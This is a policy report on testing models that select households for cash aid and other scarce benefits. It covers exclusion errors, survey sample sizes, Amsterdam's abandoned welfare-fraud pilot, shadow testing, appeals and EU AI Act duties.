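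The same paper tests its theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. In these records, 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model had an R² of 0.15. To find 75% of the people at highest risk, the employment office would have to support about 40% of jobseekers instead of 15%. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did almost as well as the full model, finding 1 to 8% fewer of them. Officials could explain such a tree to a refused applicant, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

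Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues include costs in a simulation of cash transfers in Ethiopia. Interviewing a household costs $13 and paying one costs $100, both adjusted for local prices. They start from a programme that has interviewed 20% of households and can pay 5%.

If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, that programme already has the right balance between interviews and places. An extra place does much more good than an extra interview but costs about eight times as much. As the budget grows, the government should add both together. With the utility formula and σ = 3, much of the early money should go on interviews instead, because it now matters how poor each recipient is.

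The simulation also let payment size vary while keeping interviews at 20% of households. Larger payments to fewer people did more good when the budget was small, and smaller payments to more people did more good when it was large. A programme could therefore follow the welfare model correctly and still have a high exclusion error, because it chose to give a few very poor households substantial help.

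### Paying everyone

A universal benefit removes exclusion error in principle. It needs no formula, everyone can understand the rule, and two equally poor neighbours receive the same amount. Hanna and Olken found that under medium-sized targeted programmes, households with similar consumption would get different results about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru. They add that voters may support a larger budget if everyone receives the benefit.

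The argument against covering everyone is that a fixed budget would then give the poorest very little. Hanna and Olken used national survey data to simulate proxy means tests (PMTs), varying the share of households paid. The simulated programmes aimed to help the poorest 33% in Indonesia and 28% in Peru.

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households paid in the best programme | 19% | 18% |
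| Exclusion error of that programme | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Lowest possible exclusion error with so few places | 42% | 36% |
| Yearly cost of targeting, as a share of payments | 0.8% | 1.7% |

By this measure, the best programme leaves out more than half of the households it is meant for, and still does more good than paying everyone. A simple ratio explains most of the result. It compares what an intended household receives on average with what it would get if the same budget were split equally:

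(1 − exclusion error) ÷ share of households paid

Indonesia: 0.418 ÷ 0.19 = 2.2

Peru: 0.476 ÷ 0.18 = 2.6

A universal benefit would therefore need more than twice the budget to give these households as much on average. If wider political support doubled the budget, the two options would be close. Targeting would also lose some of its advantage as its data aged. If Indonesia's exclusion error rose by 9 points over five years, as the research on outdated PMTs suggests, the ratio would fall to about 1.7, which still favours targeting.

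Universal payments would avoid the cost of targeting, but that cost is so small that avoiding it hardly strengthens the case for them. These governments also could not easily recover the payments from better-off people through income tax, because 87.5% of workers in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to pay it. Universal payments would still miss some people, because the government would need a list of every person without duplicates and a way to pay people who have no bank account.

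The advantage of targeting shrinks where the formula is weak or nearly everyone is poor. The formulas for Indonesia and Peru explained more of the variation in consumption than those for most of the nine African countries, where a PMT was barely better than equal payments to all. In Niger's programme villages, where 85% of households were poor, even a perfect ranking would have given poor households only about 18% more on average than splitting the money equally (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18). The stronger argument for selecting households in such villages is that the same money makes a larger difference when concentrated on a few families, though the model can't determine whether that is fair to their neighbours.

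Benefits for a whole category of people, which Human Rights Watch wants in Jordan, are a compromise between universal payments and means testing. They cost little to administer if the government has reliable records of age, and payments are larger than under a universal scheme because fewer people qualify. In the nine African countries, paying households with young children did about as well as a PMT. The invented family of seven would qualify twice, through its children and the grandmother. A couple just as poor, with no children or elderly parent at home, would receive nothing, even if the government had better data about them.

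## What to test before a selection model goes live

Cost comparisons depend on error rates measured in particular places and years, and these rates vary too much for one government to use another's. A government therefore has to measure its own model's errors, starting with tests that don't affect anyone's payments.

| Test | Failure it catches | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survey a random sample of all households | The model's data leave people out | Rural Togo, where half of adults had no phone |
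| Measure poverty separately from the model's inputs | The model copies its benchmark's mistakes | Rural Togo, where the benchmark was itself a PMT |
| Compare with a lottery, the present rule and the cheapest alternative | Something simpler works as well | Togo, where paying farmers first did about as well nationally |
| Test in a later year and another region | Accuracy depends on time or place | Togo, where 18-month-old data cut precision by 10–14% |
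| Calculate exclusion error for each group | A good average hides a badly served minority | Bangladesh, where the phone model was slightly less accurate for minorities |
| Rehearse registration and payment | Poor people drop out before or after the ranking | Togo, where 13 in 100 poor phone users tried to register and failed |
| Run a trial and check random refusals | Real applicants differ from the test data | Amsterdam, where live results reversed earlier ones |
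| File test appeals | Officials cannot correct known mistakes | South Africa, which barred new evidence on appeal |
| Set a retest date and a stopping rule | Accuracy fades and nobody acts | Uganda, where a PMT's exclusion error rose 3.9 points a year |

### Whom to survey and how to measure poverty

The test sample has to come from all households, not just a phone company's subscribers or the families in a social registry. Researchers can choose villages and city blocks at random, list every dwelling in them and pick households from that list. Interviewers should note whether each family has a phone, identity papers and a registry entry, but include families that have none of these. Homeless people and seasonal migrants need a separate count, because a list of dwellings omits them. If the model cannot score a household, researchers should treat it as the programme would, which usually means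 ranking it last.

The interviewers also need a measure of poverty that does not reuse the model's inputs. For a programme against lasting poverty, this measure normally comes from a long interview about consumption, conducted by people who have no part in choosing recipients. An emergency programme needs a different measure, such as recent loss of income or missed meals.

### How many households to interview

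The number of interviews depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an exclusion error p and a margin of error m, with the usual 95% confidence, the number of poor households needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384

A sample of 384 poor households is enough to estimate the exclusion error with a margin of 5 percentage points, whatever the true rate, because it is large enough for a rate of 50%, which is the hardest to estimate precisely. Interviewers do not know in advance who is poor, so if 21% of households are, they have to interview about 384 ÷ 0.21 = 1,830 households to find that many. At roughly $9.30 per household, as in the Bangladesh survey, this would cost about $17,000, or 0.3% of a $5 million programme.

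Neighbours resemble each other, so the survey needs a somewhat larger sample. If the correlation between poor neighbours' results is 0.1, a survey with 10 interviews per village, about two of them with poor households, needs about 2,030 households. With 50 interviews per village, it needs about 3,570. Visiting more villages and interviewing fewer households in each is therefore more efficient, if travel costs permit.

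A sample of 1,830 gives little information about small minorities. The table was calculated as if each group were as poor as everyone else and neighbours did not resemble one another.

| Group's share of households | Poor members among 1,830 surveyed | Margin of error | Survey needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 7 points | 3,660 |
| 20% | 77 | 11 points | 9,150 |
| 5% | 19 | 22 points | 36,600 |
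| 1% | 4 | no useful estimate | 183,000 |

If the model misses about half of the 19 poor households in the 5% group, the true exclusion error for that group could be from about 28% to 72%. A result of "no significant difference" for such a small group is therefore almost no evidence that its exclusion error is similar to that of other groups.

Interviewing 36,600 households would cost about $340,000, but there are cheaper options. If the list of dwellings records which households belong to the minority, researchers can interview 1,830 of them in addition to the main sample and adjust the weights. If they accept a margin of error of 10 points, they need only about 460 extra interviews. Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring either one, because the difference between two estimates with 5-point margins has a 7-point margin.

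### Why an invented population is not enough

Computer-generated households are an inexpensive substitute for real ones in testing, and researchers know exactly which of them are poor. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid by imitating people's moral judgements about who should come first. Nowak specified the hidden preferences of an artificial population, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover those preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, but it had not yet been trained on real data.

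A test on simulated households shows only that a model can find the pattern its designer built into the data. Suppose a designer assumes that each extra family member lowers a household's consumption by 8%, simulates a million households using that figure, and fits a model that finds the same 8%. If the true figure in the villages is 2%, the model will favour large families far too much, and simulating more households will not reveal the error.

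Nowak's test on artificial households did not predict how much the system's errors would vary across real surveys. At a quota of 15%, the system missed 22% of the poor among artificial households. On real surveys it missed 10% in data from GIFMM, a group of agencies that helps migrants in Colombia, 43% in Cox's Bazar and 62% in Kismayo, Somalia. On three of four real surveys, the system's score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 with how well households ate, but Nowak acknowledges that the score uses food consumption as an input, which accounts for some of the correlation.

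Artificial households are still useful for finding faults in a rule before it harms anyone. In Nowak's simulation, 616 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received nothing. The planning software was designed to get the most benefit per dollar, and these households cost more to help, largely because they were bigger. An agency that saw this result could change the rule before running a field test.

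### Comparisons, later years and other regions

Researchers should compare the methods on the same households, with the quota and payment rule that the programme will use. Besides the lottery baseline, they should test the present rule to see what people would gain or lose from the change. They should also test the cheapest alternative, perhaps an occupational rule or payments to families with young children, to see whether the model is worth its cost. Officials should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify switching, because the team that built the model will find almost any small lead persuasive.

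A random held-out test cannot detect whether a model will become less accurate as its data ages, so researchers can fit the model to an old survey and check it against a new one. They can test how well it works in a new region by leaving out one whole district, fitting the model to the rest and repeating this for each district. A model that has mainly learned which districts are poor will do much worse on a district left out of the fitting. If no later survey exists, the government can still launch a small programme, but it should retest sooner.

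### Rehearsing registration and payment

The survey has already identified poor households, so researchers can follow the same families through a trial run with small real payments. They should count how many try to register, how many succeed, how many the model selects and how many receive the money. A test of the model alone would have missed most of Novissi's exclusions, which happened before the ranking. Interviewers should not mention the programme during the survey, because that would make these families more likely to apply than their neighbours. With the families' consent, researchers can match them to the programme's records afterwards.

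### Running the model beside the present system

Before a model decides who receives aid, officials can test it in shadow mode, scoring real applicants with it while still selecting recipients by the existing method. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a test of a model that predicts who will become homeless, so that an agency can offer them rental assistance. In September 2022 the researchers listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, including 17 whom the existing system had missed. The test gives the model's precision, 22%, on data nobody could have used to build it. Calculating its exclusion error would also require counting the people outside the list who became homeless.

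Amsterdam's experience with its Smart Check model shows why a model needs a live trial even after careful tests. Smart Check flagged welfare applications for investigation rather than ranking applicants by need. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. A wrong flag could lead to requests for bank statements, a home visit and a delayed payment for someone who might be entitled to help.

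According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out sex, nationality and age. The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit based on the city's code and summary data, found that the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

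The city reweighted cases in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and assessed applications better than staff did.

The live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot, after the city had spent about €500,000.

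Investigations probably increased because the training data differed from real applicants. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch applicants imply that the original model caught 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. The table applies those rates to 1,000 applications, first with the share that deserved investigation in those figures and then with an assumed share of 7%.

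| | 47% deserve investigation | 7% deserve investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 31 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 89% |

Both columns use the same model. An aid model faces the same problem if researchers test it on a sample with a much higher share of poor households than the programme area, as the first Afghan comparison did. Amsterdam could have raised the score needed for a flag, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but this would not explain the reversed bias.

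Some of that reversal may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 3.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months of testing but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Because a wrong flag harmed the applicant, the city was right not to continue on live cases, but it could have kept testing in shadow mode.

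The two accounts disagree about whether the model was properly compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. The register entry describes enforcement staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, which could explain both accounts. Staff can find wrong flags this way, but they cannot learn whom caseworkers would have chosen. In an aid programme, officials would also need to check a random sample of the people the model rejected, to find those wrongly excluded.

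Amsterdam also tested only the groups it had thought of, which did not include parents. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality widened that gap. An aid agency should therefore list the groups at risk before seeing any results, and ask recipients' organisations to add to the list.

### Appeals, retesting and a rule for stopping

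The appeal process needs testing like any other part of the system. Officials could recruit volunteers whose files contain a known mistake, such as a car they don't own, have them appeal through the usual channels, and count how many corrections arrive before the next payment. Some volunteers should have no phone and little schooling. Asking people whether they like having a right of appeal is a poor substitute for this test. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

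The expected loss of accuracy determines when to retest. If a model is 5 points more accurate than the next-best method and loses 1.7 points a year while the alternative stays the same, its lead disappears in about three years. Retesting after 18 months would leave time to repair the model, but the retest should happen sooner if there is a crisis, phone prices change or the scoring rules leak.

Officials should write the stopping rule before they see any results, because the pass mark is easy to move afterwards. Nowak reports lowering the requirement on one check from 0.95 to 0.70 after a compressed version of the AllotNet model scored 0.77. Nowak had a reason for the change, but a government under pressure to launch will usually find a reason to lower its pass mark too.

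A workable rule might stop new selections if the model's exclusion error is no lower than the current method's, or if its error for any listed group exceeds a fixed limit. The rule should also specify what replaces the model, so that families do not lose payments while officials decide. The replacement will also make errors. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it returned to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

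### What European law requires in advance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Examples in *Essential Services*, a European Commission guide to the law, include ranking applicants for income support when resources are limited and flagging applications for investigation. A poverty ranking and a model like Amsterdam's would both be high-risk.

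Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the contents:

- how, for how long and how often the body will use the system;
- which people and groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

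The body must send the results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Article 27 does not require it to measure exclusion errors, so a ministry could describe the risk of missing poor people without measuring it. Amsterdam had completed a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, but neither showed what the live pilot later revealed. Other parts of the Act require developers to use test data that meet quality standards.

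These duties do not apply to benefit systems until 2 December 2027. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then. The amendment also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, which makes it easier to calculate errors by group. Developers may test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch if they follow a testing plan.

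The Act does not bind a ministry in Togo or Bangladesh that chooses aid recipients in its own country. Nowak notes that even within Europe, this category covers a charity's own aid list only if the charity is acting for a public authority. Most programmes that use phone data or satellite images would therefore adopt such tests only voluntarily or because a donor insisted.

### Housing, medical care and other scarce goods

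The same tests apply wherever officials use predictions to allocate scarce places, although the best alternative differs. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research finding that early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. They also cite a study of eviction prevention in which outreach to selected individuals did much better than outreach to whole neighbourhoods. They conclude that such choices depend on the setting, so a housing agency cannot assume that either result will hold for its own tenants.

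It is harder to measure who needed help when the help prevents the outcome that the model predicts. A cash payment does not change how poor a household was before selection, but rental assistance may stop a family from becoming homeless. Suppose a model lists 100 people, 40 of whom would lose their homes without help, and the existing programme saves 8 of them. Only 32 will lose their homes, and the other 8 will look like the model's mistakes. Researchers should therefore record who received help during a shadow run and report results for those people separately.

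A model that finds the people at highest risk may still miss those who would benefit most from help. The difference can be large in medical care, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a treatment can save. Only a randomised trial can measure who benefits most, and the researchers who built the rental-assistance model planned one.

Hospital records have a gap like the one in phone data. They contain diagnoses only for people who have seen a doctor, so someone who could never afford a visit may look healthy. A household survey with a medical examination would include such people, whom a test sample drawn from patients would miss. Appeals also have to be faster than in a cash programme, because a wrongly rejected family can receive back payments but a patient may not survive the wait. A hospital's rehearsal should therefore measure how long a doctor takes to overrule the model.
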